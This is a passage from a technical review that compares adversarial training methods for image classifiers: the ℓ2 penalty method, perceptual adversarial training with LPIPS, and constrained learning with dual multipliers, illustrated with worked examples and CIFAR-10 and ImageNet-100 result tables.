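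The size of the noise is similarly unclear. They give its variance as 0.01, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but their finished perturbations average 1.31 on the trained model. Either the penalty removes most of the noise in five steps, or 0.01 is the standard deviation, which would give a starting norm of about 0.55. Laidlaw and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.01.

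The attack is a simplified version of Fast-LPA, the penalised attack used in PAT. Fast-LPA has a similar schedule, in which the penalty weight rises to 10 while the step size falls to a tenth of the LPIPS threshold, and it also omits projection. But it takes ten steps, scales each step by its LPIPS length, and penalises only the distance above the threshold. The two methods being compared therefore differ in more than their distance measure.

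Laidlaw and colleagues tested how the penalty-weight and step-size schedules affect PAT on CIFAR-10. With both schedules, the model classified 21.9% of images correctly under every attack in their set, and its unseen mean accuracy was 45.6%. Holding the penalty weight constant lowered these figures to 8.1% and 42.1%. Also holding the step size constant gave 19.6% and 49.2%, a higher unseen mean than with both schedules. If Azizmalayeri and Rohban's attack behaves similarly, the two schedules need to suit each other, but a rising penalty weight isn't essential for a high unseen mean.

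### Larger perturbations for confident predictions

Perturbations can differ in size from image to image even when the penalty weight is the same for all of them. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attacked the CIFAR-10 test images and plotted the size of each perturbation against the probability that the model gave to the correct class before the attack. PGD's perturbations were roughly constant in size. Those from their own attack and from Fast-LPA grew with the model's confidence in the correct class, and images that the model confidently misclassified received almost no perturbation.

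They relate this to two earlier methods: MART, which treats misclassified examples differently during training, and instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), which gives each example its own budget. The idea behind all three is that a picture the model already gets wrong needs no further distortion, while the model can learn more from a stronger attack on a picture it classifies confidently. Azizmalayeri's (2021) master's thesis on the same method, *Adversarial Robustness Against Perceptual and Unforeseen Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, gives choosing the perturbation size for each example as the main reason the method works. If so, the multiplier is useful because it varies the size, and another way of varying it might work equally well. Azizmalayeri and Rohban tried fixed-budget training with smaller budgets for less confident predictions and found that this helped too.

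However, the published formula doesn't fully explain the pattern. Suppose the margin loss rises by 4 per unit of ℓ2 distance and the penalty is less than 4 per unit. If the loss has no upper limit, the attack gains as much from moving a confidently classified image as from moving one the model already gets wrong, so it should move both equally far.

A cap on the loss would produce the observed pattern. Suppose the loss stops rising once a wrong class scores as high as the right one. A picture on which the right class leads by 2 then needs a perturbation of 0.5 to reach the cap, and one with a lead of 6 needs 1.5. On a misclassified picture the loss is already at the cap, so only the penalty acts, and it shrinks the perturbation towards zero.

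Carlini and Wagner's original loss includes a cap of this kind. The formula in Laidlaw and colleagues has none, and the preprint by Azizmalayeri and Rohban doesn't mention one. The loss surface may instead flatten around misclassified images for some other reason. Whether the method uses a cap matters for reproducing it, because a cap would control the size of the perturbation at least as directly as the penalty coefficient does.

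### The experiments

Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100. They first trained every model for three epochs on unaltered images, and used the same learning-rate schedule for all of them. On CIFAR-10 they compared their method with 13 other models, including TRADES, MART, IAAT, PAT and several versions of PGD training. On ImageNet-100 they had limited computing resources, so they compared it with only four models, PAT and three that used fixed-budget training with ℓ2, ℓ∞ and JPEG attacks.

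Because of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, they adjusted each method's perturbation size until clean accuracy was similar. They therefore trained the ℓ2 model with a budget of 1.3, which is larger than the budget of 1.0 in the ℓ2 test and almost equal to the average size of their own attack's perturbations on the finished model, 1.31. Clean accuracy matches very closely for PAT but less closely for the other models. The ℓ2 model on CIFAR-10 has 1.8 points less clean accuracy than theirs, and some other comparison models differ by more.

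The unseen mean covers the same attacks for every model tested on a given dataset. It leaves out ℓ2, ℓ∞ and LPIPS attacks, and on ImageNet-100 also JPEG, because at least one of the compared methods trained on them. Most of the remaining attacks are the warps, recolourings and simulated weather described earlier. PGD₀, used only on CIFAR-10, can change just a few pixels, but by any amount. The last two are Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur.

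These are the results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of pictures classified correctly:

| Alteration | Fixed ℓ2 budget | PAT | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.59 | 80.31 | 80.43 |
| Recolouring | 53.57 | 66.45 | 69.14 |
| StAdv warp | 19.73 | 45.31 | 41.57 |
| Elastic warp | 26.67 | 34.02 | 36.83 |
| JPEG | 60.14 | 48.16 | 61.37 |
| PGD₀ | 63.30 | 57.22 | 63.37 |
| Noise | 52.30 | 39.06 | 52.93 |
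| Blur | 58.35 | 55.89 | 62.36 |
| **Unseen mean** | 47.72 | 49.44 | 55.37 |

The 5.9-point lead over PAT is the main result because PAT had the second-best unseen mean of all the models. MART and IAAT, both trained with ℓ∞ attacks, scored 43.0% and 42.4%, about 2 points better than plain ℓ∞ training but well below the ℓ2 model.

The penalised model also did better than the ℓ2 model on ℓ2 attacks, with 54.2% against 51.5% at a budget of 1.0, and it was ahead at budgets of 0.75 and 1.25 as well. It was less robust than the ℓ∞ model to ℓ∞ attacks, with 48.1% against 53.4%.

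On ImageNet-100 the lead over PAT was smaller but more consistent:

| Alteration | Fixed ℓ2 budget | PAT | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 70.14 | 70.11 | 69.95 |
| Recolouring | 21.67 | 32.10 | 34.32 |
| StAdv warp | 16.58 | 34.54 | 35.26 |
| Elastic warp | 40.70 | 46.92 | 47.86 |
| Fog | 17.54 | 16.17 | 17.16 |
| Gabor | 50.62 | 52.92 | 54.24 |
| Snow | 34.70 | 39.36 | 42.84 |
| Noise | 25.06 | 18.66 | 29.43 |
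| Blur | 60.67 | 58.09 | 62.95 |
| **Unseen mean** | 33.44 | 37.35 | 40.51 |

Here the penalised model beat PAT on every alteration in the table and on the four attacks left out of the unseen mean. One of those four was LPA, the full version of the attack PAT trains on, and the penalised model scored 8.9% on it against PAT's 6.4%.

### Where the gain comes from

The method's lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training comes from different sources than its lead over PAT. On CIFAR-10, recolouring and the two warps account for 89% of the lead over the ℓ2 model, and the two models are within about a point of each other on JPEG, PGD₀ and noise. On ImageNet-100, the same three attacks account for 68% of the lead, and snow accounts for another 14%.

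On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the penalised model's lead over PAT comes from recolouring and the warps, because a loss of 3.7 points on StAdv offsets most of the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points on the other two. JPEG and noise account for 65% of the lead, and blur and PGD₀ for the rest. So the penalised model roughly matches PAT on recolouring and warps, where the ℓ2 model is weak, and does at least as well as the ℓ2 model on the alterations where PAT is weak.

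The best evidence for Azizmalayeri and Rohban's position is that a method with no perceptual distance recovered most of the protection against warps and recolouring that Laidlaw and colleagues had attributed to LPIPS. LPIPS doesn't seem necessary for that protection, at least at this level of clean accuracy.

The results are less clear about whether the penalty is responsible, because their attack also differs from standard ℓ2 PGD in its loss function, number of steps, shrinking step size and lack of projection. The way it scales gradients might also contribute. Standard ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which changes every colour value by the full step. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban instead scaled gradients by their largest entry, without using a penalty, the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 model's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 45.6% to 43.1% at a budget of 8, and from 18.0% to 10.6% at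 a budget of 16.

The choice of alterations also affects the size of the lead. Noise and blur are reasonable tests of robustness to unfamiliar pictures, but the claim is about unforeseen attacks. An attacker searches for the model's weaknesses, whereas noise and blur aren't tuned to the model. Without noise and blur, the lead over PAT falls from 5.9 to 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.2 to 1.6 on ImageNet-100. Noise alone accounts for 43% of the original ImageNet-100 lead. But the lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training grows from 7.6 to 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 7.1 to 8.3 on ImageNet-100.

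A lead of 1.6 points is hard to interpret without repeated training runs, and the preprint reports a single result for each model. Results on individual attacks seem to shift by several points with changes in training. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban used early stopping, which ends training before the model overfits, in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 training, accuracy on the elastic attack rose from 26.7% to 33.7%. That removes more than two thirds of the penalised model's 10-point lead on that attack. Mean accuracy on unseen attacks rose by only 1 point, though, and the early-stopped model had lower clean accuracy. The penalised model's overall lead over ℓ2 training is too large for this kind of variation to explain easily.

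Averages also hide a model's worst case, which an attacker with a choice of methods would exploit. On CIFAR-10 the lowest score against any unseen alteration was 36.8% for the penalised model, 34.0% for PAT and 19.7% for the ℓ2 model. On ImageNet-100 the lowest scores were 17.2%, 16.2% and 16.6%, in the same order, so the penalised model led by only 0.6 points. The "union mean" that Azizmalayeri and Rohban report is an average over all the attacks, seen and unseen, not the stricter union accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

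### Computing cost

Each step of the attack takes about as much computation as a PGD step, since the ℓ2 norm takes almost no time to compute. Five steps therefore need about half the computation of the ten that developers commonly use in PGD training. Counting the final pass that updates the model, a training iteration needs about as much computation as 6 steps instead of 11.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimate that a Fast-LPA step takes 1.2 times as long as one of theirs when AlexNet, a small network, computes the LPIPS distance. With ten steps, Fast-LPA would take 2.4 times as long as their attack. They give no measured training times. Laidlaw and colleagues count 21 forward and 11 backward passes for ten steps of Fast-LPA when the classifier computes its own LPIPS distance, compared with five of each for a five-step PGD attack. PAT saves some of this computation by attacking only the pictures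 the model already classifies correctly.

### Stronger attacks and a third dataset

Most of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results come from 40-step PGD. Azizmalayeri and Rohban checked two of the models with AutoAttack, the stronger suite:

| Dataset and attack | PAT, PGD | PAT, AutoAttack | ℓ2 penalty, PGD | ℓ2 penalty, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.19 | 33.75 | 48.12 | 38.47 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 46.19 | 39.21 | 54.17 | 44.98 |
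| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 43.14 | 37.18 | 46.47 | 40.23 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 43.29 | 37.51 | 46.59 | 39.80 |

Their model stayed ahead of PAT in all four AutoAttack comparisons, so weak testing doesn't explain its lead on these attacks. But PGD had overstated the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 9 to 10 points. AutoAttack covers only the pixel norms, so we can't tell from this check whether the warping and recolouring attacks, on which the model beat ℓ2 training, were similarly weak.

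To check whether the method was merely fitted to two familiar datasets, they also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of five kinds of flower. It withstood ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD over a range of budgets better than models that had the advantage of training on those same attacks. This suggests that the method may be a stronger form of adversarial training in general, but the experiment included no warps, recolourings or other unseen families of attack.

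Azizmalayeri and Rohban published a journal version in *Machine Learning* in 2023 and released their code. The journal version reports the same main gains on the same three datasets.

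## The case that the distance measure gives broader robustness

Laidlaw and colleagues instead argue that fixed-budget training is weak because it covers too narrow a set of perturbations. They expect a model to withstand unfamiliar attacks if its training covers nearly every change that people can't see. The distance measure defines that set, and the Lagrangian only makes it easier to search.

### Training on invisible changes

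Let d* be the true perceptual distance between two pictures, meaning how different they look to a person, and let ε* be the threshold below which they look the same. The perceptual threat model consists of all altered pictures within ε* of the original that fool the classifier. Small pixel changes, slight warps and slight recolourings lie almost entirely inside this set, so a model that withstands the whole set should withstand each of them. A patch pasted onto a picture lies outside the set because people can see it, so the argument for PAT covers only invisible attacks.

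Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. LPIPS runs both pictures through an image classifier. At every location in the picture, each layer of the classifier produces a list of activations, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and divides it by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height. It then joins the lists from all the chosen layers into one long vector, φ(x). The distance is

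d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose a layer has four locations and two channels, and the activations at one location change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, they change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. Dividing by √4 gives an LPIPS distance of 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because only the proportions between channels matter. With the five AlexNet layers used here, the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, and the training budgets below range from 0.5 to 1.

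The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. They train two versions of PAT. PAT-AlexNet measures distance with a separate, fixed AlexNet. PAT-self uses the network being trained, so its distance measure changes during training.

### Searching within an LPIPS budget

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) keeps the hard limit d ≤ ε and alternates steps and projections, as PGD does. To choose a step of LPIPS size η, it replaces the loss and the activations with linear approximations and solves

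max over δ of ∇L · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and J is the matrix of rates at which the activations change with each colour value. The best step points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, which favours changes that raise the loss without moving the activations much. For example, if two independent changes raise the loss equally but the first moves the activations twice as far, the attack makes the second change four times as large. JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of JᵀJ with vectors.

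Projection is also difficult because the pictures within a given LPIPS distance form an irregular region. One method, bisection, moves the altered picture straight back towards the original until it is within the distance limit. Another, based on Newton's method, looks for a permitted picture close to the altered one. The same PAT-trained ImageNet-100 model had 45.2% accuracy against PPGD with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. The measured robustness therefore depends heavily on how well the attack projects.

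The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the budget. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, a picture at distance 0.4 incurs no penalty and one at 0.7 incurs a penalty of 2.

Because LPA applies no penalty at distances up to ε, it can reproduce a hard budget. Suppose the loss rises by 4 per unit of LPIPS distance. The attack's objective then also rises by 4 per unit up to ε. Beyond ε, it rises by 3 per unit if λ is 1 but falls by 6 per unit if λ is 10. Any λ above 4 therefore makes ε the best distance. This supports the view that PAT uses the Lagrangian to solve the budgeted problem rather than to replace it with a different one.

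LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the picture ends up outside the budget, the attack multiplies λ by 10 before the next round. After five rounds, it projects any picture still outside the budget back into it.

That is too slow for training, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which runs a single round of ten steps, raises λ from about 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. Ten steps of PPGD with bisection would take about nine times as many forward passes through the network.

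The shortcut can leave pictures well outside the budget. In the example with slope 4, λ stays below 4 for the first six steps, which total 2.9ε. The last four steps can bring the picture back by only 0.6ε, so it could finish at 2.3ε. Laidlaw and colleagues accept such overshoots in training, and adding a projection made the trained model much less robust.

### Comparing LPIPS with human judgements

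To test whether LPIPS matches what people notice, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw an ImageNet-100 picture and an altered version of it in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each. The paper reports about 1,000 answers for each attack at each budget, but its total of 14,000 works out to about 670. As a check, participants also saw identical pairs, and they called 4.1% of those different.

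These are the results at the medium budgets. The last column gives the share of pictures that a model trained on the same attack got wrong:

| Attack | Pairs called different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 11% | 44.3% |
| ℓ2 | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv warp | 17% | 34.7% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 27% | 98.4% |

PPGD was harder to notice than the ℓ2 attack and more successful, which suggests that using LPIPS helps to find damaging changes that people miss. LPA was far more successful than either, but participants noticed it in about a quarter of pairs, so calling it "imperceptible" is an overstatement.

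For each attack and budget, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that participants called different. Of the networks they tried for computing LPIPS, AlexNet gave the highest correlation, 0.94. Even an untrained network gave a higher correlation than ℓ2 distance. But these correlations are between averages, so they don't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a particular picture.

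They also measured the size of perturbations from five attack families. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances differed widely between families, while the LPIPS distances were similar. Their main explanation is that one moderate LPIPS budget can therefore include all five families. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include the warps and recolourings would also include huge pixel changes, and training on those would ruin the model.

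The overlap between attacks is weaker evidence. Nearly every picture that an ℓ2 attack or a warp could make a model misclassify was also vulnerable to LPA, which Laidlaw and colleagues take as a sign that the LPIPS set contains the other two. But LPA left even the most robust ImageNet-100 model with only 2.4% accuracy, and an attack that succeeds on almost every picture will overlap with any other attack.

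### PAT's results and their cost in clean accuracy

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, union accuracy covers the four attacks in the table:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% |
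| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Worst of all attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

PAT's gain in union accuracy comes mainly from the warps, where ℓp training does very badly. In exchange, PAT is less robust to pixel changes than models trained on them. PAT-self roughly ties with the model trained on the worst of all the attacks, with slightly lower clean accuracy. This is still impressive because PAT uses none of the four attacks in training and takes a quarter of the time.

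On ImageNet-100 the set also includes the JPEG attack:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

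The best evidence for PAT is the comparison between PAT-AlexNet and ℓ2 training on this dataset. They have almost the same accuracy on clean images and under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks. But PAT-AlexNet is 16 points better on warps and 10 points better on recolouring, and its union accuracy is twice as high.

The paper's other summary measure, unseen mean accuracy, makes PAT's lead look larger than it is, because each model's average leaves out the attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, unseen mean accuracy is 25.3% for ℓ2 training and 48.5% for PAT-AlexNet. The ℓ2 model's average excludes its 47.8% under ℓ2 and includes its 0.3% under LPA, while PAT's average excludes LPA. Over the four attacks in the CIFAR-10 table, the averages are 37% for ℓ2 training, 46% for PAT-self and 49% for PAT-AlexNet. On ImageNet-100, over the same five attacks, they are 40% for ℓ2 training and 46% for PAT-self.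 On these averages, PAT leads by 7 to 11 points instead of 15 to 23.

PAT also did better overall on random corruptions such as blur and simulated weather. Laidlaw and colleagues scored each model by how much the corruptions raised its error relative to the increase for AlexNet, so lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, both PAT models scored about 0.50 and the ℓ2 model scored 0.54, though the ℓ2 model did better on noise.

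PAT-AlexNet's high union accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes with clean accuracy 13 points below that of ℓ2 training. Reducing its LPIPS budget from 1 to 0.7 raised clean accuracy to 80.0% but lowered union accuracy to 16.7% and accuracy on warps from 64.5% to 33.2%. The PAT-self variant with a constant λ matched the clean accuracy of ℓ2 training at 85.1%, and its union accuracy of 8.1% was about twice that of ℓ2 training. So at equal clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, PAT still has higher union accuracy than ℓ2 training, but by a much smaller margin.

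Other defences show a similar pattern. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 models across nine types of attack. The three with the best worst-case scores, including a PAT model, had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the effect of the budget by how nearly it covers the test attacks. Measured with AlexNet, their CIFAR-10 test attacks have an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, only slightly more than the budget of 1. For PAT-self, the average distance is 0.88 and the budget is 0.5, so that model has to generalise further.

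Perturbation size matters even within one family. PAT-AlexNet withstood warps better than a model trained on warps, which scored 53.9%. Doubling the warp budget in training raised that model's accuracy on warps of the original size to 76.1%, well above PAT's. Some of PAT's advantage on warps may therefore come from training on larger distortions.

### The challenge from the ℓ2 penalty

Training with Azizmalayeri and Rohban's ℓ2 penalty brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 warps to within 4 points of PAT's, which is a problem for the coverage argument. If ℓ2 training fails on warps because an ordinary ℓ2 budget doesn't include them, replacing the budget with a penalty of similar average size shouldn't help much.

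Their tests are less decisive as a comparison with PAT, because many of them use plainly visible changes, such as fog, snow, strong noise and blur, which PAT isn't meant to cover. On the attack types that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the ℓ2 penalty's average lead over PAT shrinks to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 (53.3% against 50.3%) and 2.5 points on ImageNet-100 (43.0% against 40.5%). The case for PAT is based mainly on union accuracy, which Azizmalayeri and Rohban don't report, so we don't know which method would do better on that measure.

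### When LPIPS and human vision disagree

LPIPS uses a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. If LPIPS gives an invisible change a large distance, PAT won't train on that change. If LPIPS gives a visible change a small distance, PAT will train on pictures more distorted than intended.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) found both faults in LPIPS. Changes that were small to the eye and in ℓ2 distance could raise the LPIPS distance to between 1.7 and 3.1 times the average distance between different pictures in the dataset. An attack could also move a picture far from the original without increasing its LPIPS distance. It could move the picture about five times as far as it could under E-LPIPS, a more robust version of LPIPS that combines comparisons over many random transformations.

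Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tested the first fault on ImageNet-100. They changed each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which pushed almost every picture past an LPIPS distance of 0.5. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but that is doubtful. A change of 0.05 is about 13 on the 0–255 scale, and participants in the PAT study noticed ℓ∞ attacks in 39% of pairs when the budget was only 8.

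Ghazanfari and colleagues then used adversarial training to relearn the weights that LPIPS puts on AlexNet's channels, and attacked PAT models within a budget of 0.5 under the new measure, R-LPIPS. PAT-AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. PAT may therefore fail to protect against some invisible attacks. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbations, at least in their ℓ∞ tests, so the same budget may allow larger changes under R-LPIPS. They judged the altered pictures indistinguishable from the originals but did not report a test with participants. They left training a classifier with R-LPIPS to future work.

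Perceptual metrics other than LPIPS have this problem too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that invisible perturbations often change which of two pictures a metric scores as closer to a third, while people's judgement stays the same. *LipSim* (2023) found that a small ℓ2 attack raised the average distance given by DreamSim, a newer metric, from 0 to 0.6.

### Perceptual threat models since 2024

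Adversarial training can make a metric both more robust and closer to human judgement. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used ℓ∞ attacks to fine-tune the image network of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They tested it on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. Before fine-tuning, one version of CLIP agreed with people 87.2% of the time without an attack and 0% of the time with a small ℓ∞ attack on the reference picture. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 92.3% and 81.9%. R-LPIPS scored 71.6% and 16.2%, and DreamSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, scored 96.2% and 0.5%.

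The result may help explain why PAT-self works despite the fragility of LPIPS, since PAT-self measures distance with a network that is being adversarially trained. However, NIGHTS tests similarity in features such as pose, shape and colour, whereas a threat model for invisible attacks needs to predict whether people can see any difference at all. A metric could do well at one task and badly at the other. Croce and colleagues apply their metrics to image search and content filtering, and do not test whether they would improve PAT.

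Other recent proposals look beyond perceptual distance. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) classifies PAT as an approximation to the true set of attacks and asks whether generative models could learn that set and supply realistic perturbations for training. It gives PAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.6%, but that figure is the clean accuracy of PAT-AlexNet. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) proposes a measure called Projected Displacement, which uses the training data to estimate the boundaries between classes. Under this measure, the same amount of change can count as safe in one direction and unsafe in another, and the limits differ between images. The paper leaves open how to train a model to be robust under this measure.

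## The case for constraining ordinary accuracy instead

The multiplier that Robey and colleagues put on the clean loss comes from a constrained problem, in which Δ is the fixed set of permitted perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to E[ L(θ, x, y) ] ≤ ρ

The developer chooses ρ, the highest acceptable average clean loss. Robey (2024) restates this work in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and adds that the theory also covers the reverse problem of minimising clean loss subject to a limit on worst-case loss.

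### A requirement instead of a weight

Robey and colleagues' first objection to a fixed weight like the one in TRADES is that it may suit one task but not another. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) argues, in a related setting, that the requirement should depend only on the problem, but the weight that achieves it also depends on the amount of data, the model and the training algorithm. A developer who switches to a larger network can therefore keep the same ρ and let training find the new weight, which *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) treats as a variable to optimise.

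By the shadow-price argument, the final multiplier ν is the rate at which the best attainable worst-case loss would fall if the developer relaxed ρ. A large ν means that the clean requirement substantially limits robustness.

Robey and colleagues' second objection to fixed weights concerns new data. Learning theory usually bounds the weighted sum of the losses, and the sum can stay the same while its parts change. Suppose the worst-case loss is 0.9 and the clean loss 0.3 in training, but 0.7 and 0.5 on new pictures. With equal weights the sum is 1.2 both times, although the clean loss has risen by two thirds. Their own guarantee weakens this objection, because it assumes that each loss carries over to new data separately for every model in the class, including those trained with a fixed weight. The constraint's advantage is that training aims at a loss level chosen in advance.

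That level, however, limits the loss rather than the error rate. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.1 means an error rate of at most about 14%. Robey and colleagues reached 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.8, but at that value the same calculation doesn't limit the error rate at all. A developer who needs a particular accuracy still has to try several values of ρ.

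### From one worst perturbation to a distribution

Robey and colleagues also rewrite the attacker's problem. They begin by giving each picture a ceiling, t, on its loss:

min over θ and t of E[ t(x, y) ], subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ t(x, y) for almost every x, y and δ ∈ Δ

In this epigraph form, minimisation lowers each ceiling to the highest loss that any permitted perturbation causes, so the problem has the same answer as before. Each picture now has one ceiling but infinitely many constraints, one for each permitted perturbation, which is why the paper's title calls the problem "semi-infinite".

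A case with three permitted perturbations shows what the Lagrangian does. Let their losses be 1, 2 and 4, and give the three constraints multipliers π₁, π₂ and π₃, none of them negative. The Lagrangian for this picture is

t + π₁(1 − t) + π₂(2 − t) + π₃(4 − t) = t(1 − π₁ − π₂ − π₃) + π₁ + 2π₂ + 4π₃

Since t can be any number, minimising over it gives minus infinity unless the multipliers add up to 1. The multipliers are also nonnegative, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the dual problem is to choose the probabilities that give the highest average loss. The solution puts all the probability on the third perturbation, whose loss of 4 is the original worst case.

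With a continuous set of perturbations, the multipliers form a probability density π(δ | x, y), which Robey and colleagues write as λ. Their Proposition 3.1 turns adversarial training into

min over θ of max over π of E over (x, y) of E over δ ∼ π of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The average loss is linear in the distribution π, even if the loss has many separate peaks as the perturbation δ varies. The attacker's problem therefore has no misleading local peaks, but the attacker must now find a distribution instead of a single perturbation. Fixing π in advance, for instance as Gaussian noise, gives ordinary training on randomly altered pictures.

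The proposition allows only densities, which can't put positive probability on a single point. Robey and colleagues conclude that training doesn't need the exact worst perturbation. If one perturbation is worse than all the others, no density reaches the maximum, although densities concentrated around that perturbation can come arbitrarily close. In *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*, Moro and Chamon (2024) use a supremum instead of a maximum in the corresponding formula. They train networks to satisfy an equation under every square-integrable distribution of test points, because a fixed distribution such as the uniform one isn't enough.

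If the loss is square-integrable, the density has a closed form. The derivation adds a limit on how concentrated π may be, measured by the integral of π². With multipliers for this limit and for the condition that π integrates to 1, the best density at each δ maximises

L · π − (s/2) · π² − μ · π

where L is the loss at that δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives Proposition 3.2:

π(δ | x, y) = max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ) / s

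Perturbations with a loss below the cutoff μ have zero probability. For those with a loss above μ, the density is proportional to the difference between the loss and μ. The number s, which Robey and colleagues write as γ, controls how spread out the distribution is. Choosing s also determines μ, because the total probability must be 1.

For example, suppose δ ranges from 0 to 1 and the loss equals δ, so the worst-case loss is 1. With s = 0.5, the cutoff is 0, the density is 2δ and the average loss is 0.67. With s = 0.045, the cutoff is 0.7 and the average loss rises to 0.9.

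Robey and colleagues call the distribution over-smoothed when μ = 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss. As s approaches zero, μ approaches the highest loss and the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbation, as in standard adversarial training. Their algorithm uses the over-smoothed version, which avoids finding μ and s for every picture.

The multiplier s sets the penalty for concentrating probability, regardless of the size of the perturbation. A perturbation at the edge of Δ is penalised no more than one near the centre, and a perturbation outside Δ always has zero probability. The new form of the problem therefore covers exactly the same attacks as the old one.

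### What the guarantee covers

A developer has only N training examples, so Robey and colleagues solve the dual of the constrained problem on those:

D = max over ν ≥ 0 of min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, xₙ + δ, yₙ) + ν( L(θ, xₙ, yₙ) − ρ ) ]

Their Proposition 4.4 adapts a result from *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). It compares D with P, the lowest worst-case loss that any model satisfying the constraint can achieve on the full data distribution. The loss must be convex in the model's outputs and change by at most M per unit of change in them. There are three further assumptions:

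- The model class is rich. For any two models and any weighted average of their outputs, some single model matches that average to within α on every input.
- A strictly feasible solution exists, meaning that some model has an average clean loss below ρ − Mα.
- Uniform convergence holds. For every model in the class, the training average is within ζ_R of the true average for the worst-case loss and within ζ_N for the clean loss, and both errors shrink as N grows.

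Under these assumptions, with high probability,

|P − D| ≤ Mα + (1 + ν̄) · max(ζ_R, ζ_N)

and at least one model that minimises the training Lagrangian at the optimal ν also satisfies

E[ L(θ, x, y) ] ≤ ρ + ζ_N

Here ν̄ is the larger of two optimal multipliers, one for the training sample and one for the full distribution. If M = 1, α = 0.01, ν̄ = 2, ζ_R = 0.05 and ζ_N = 0.02, then D is within 0.16 of P (near-optimality), and the clean loss exceeds its limit by at most 0.02 (near-feasibility).

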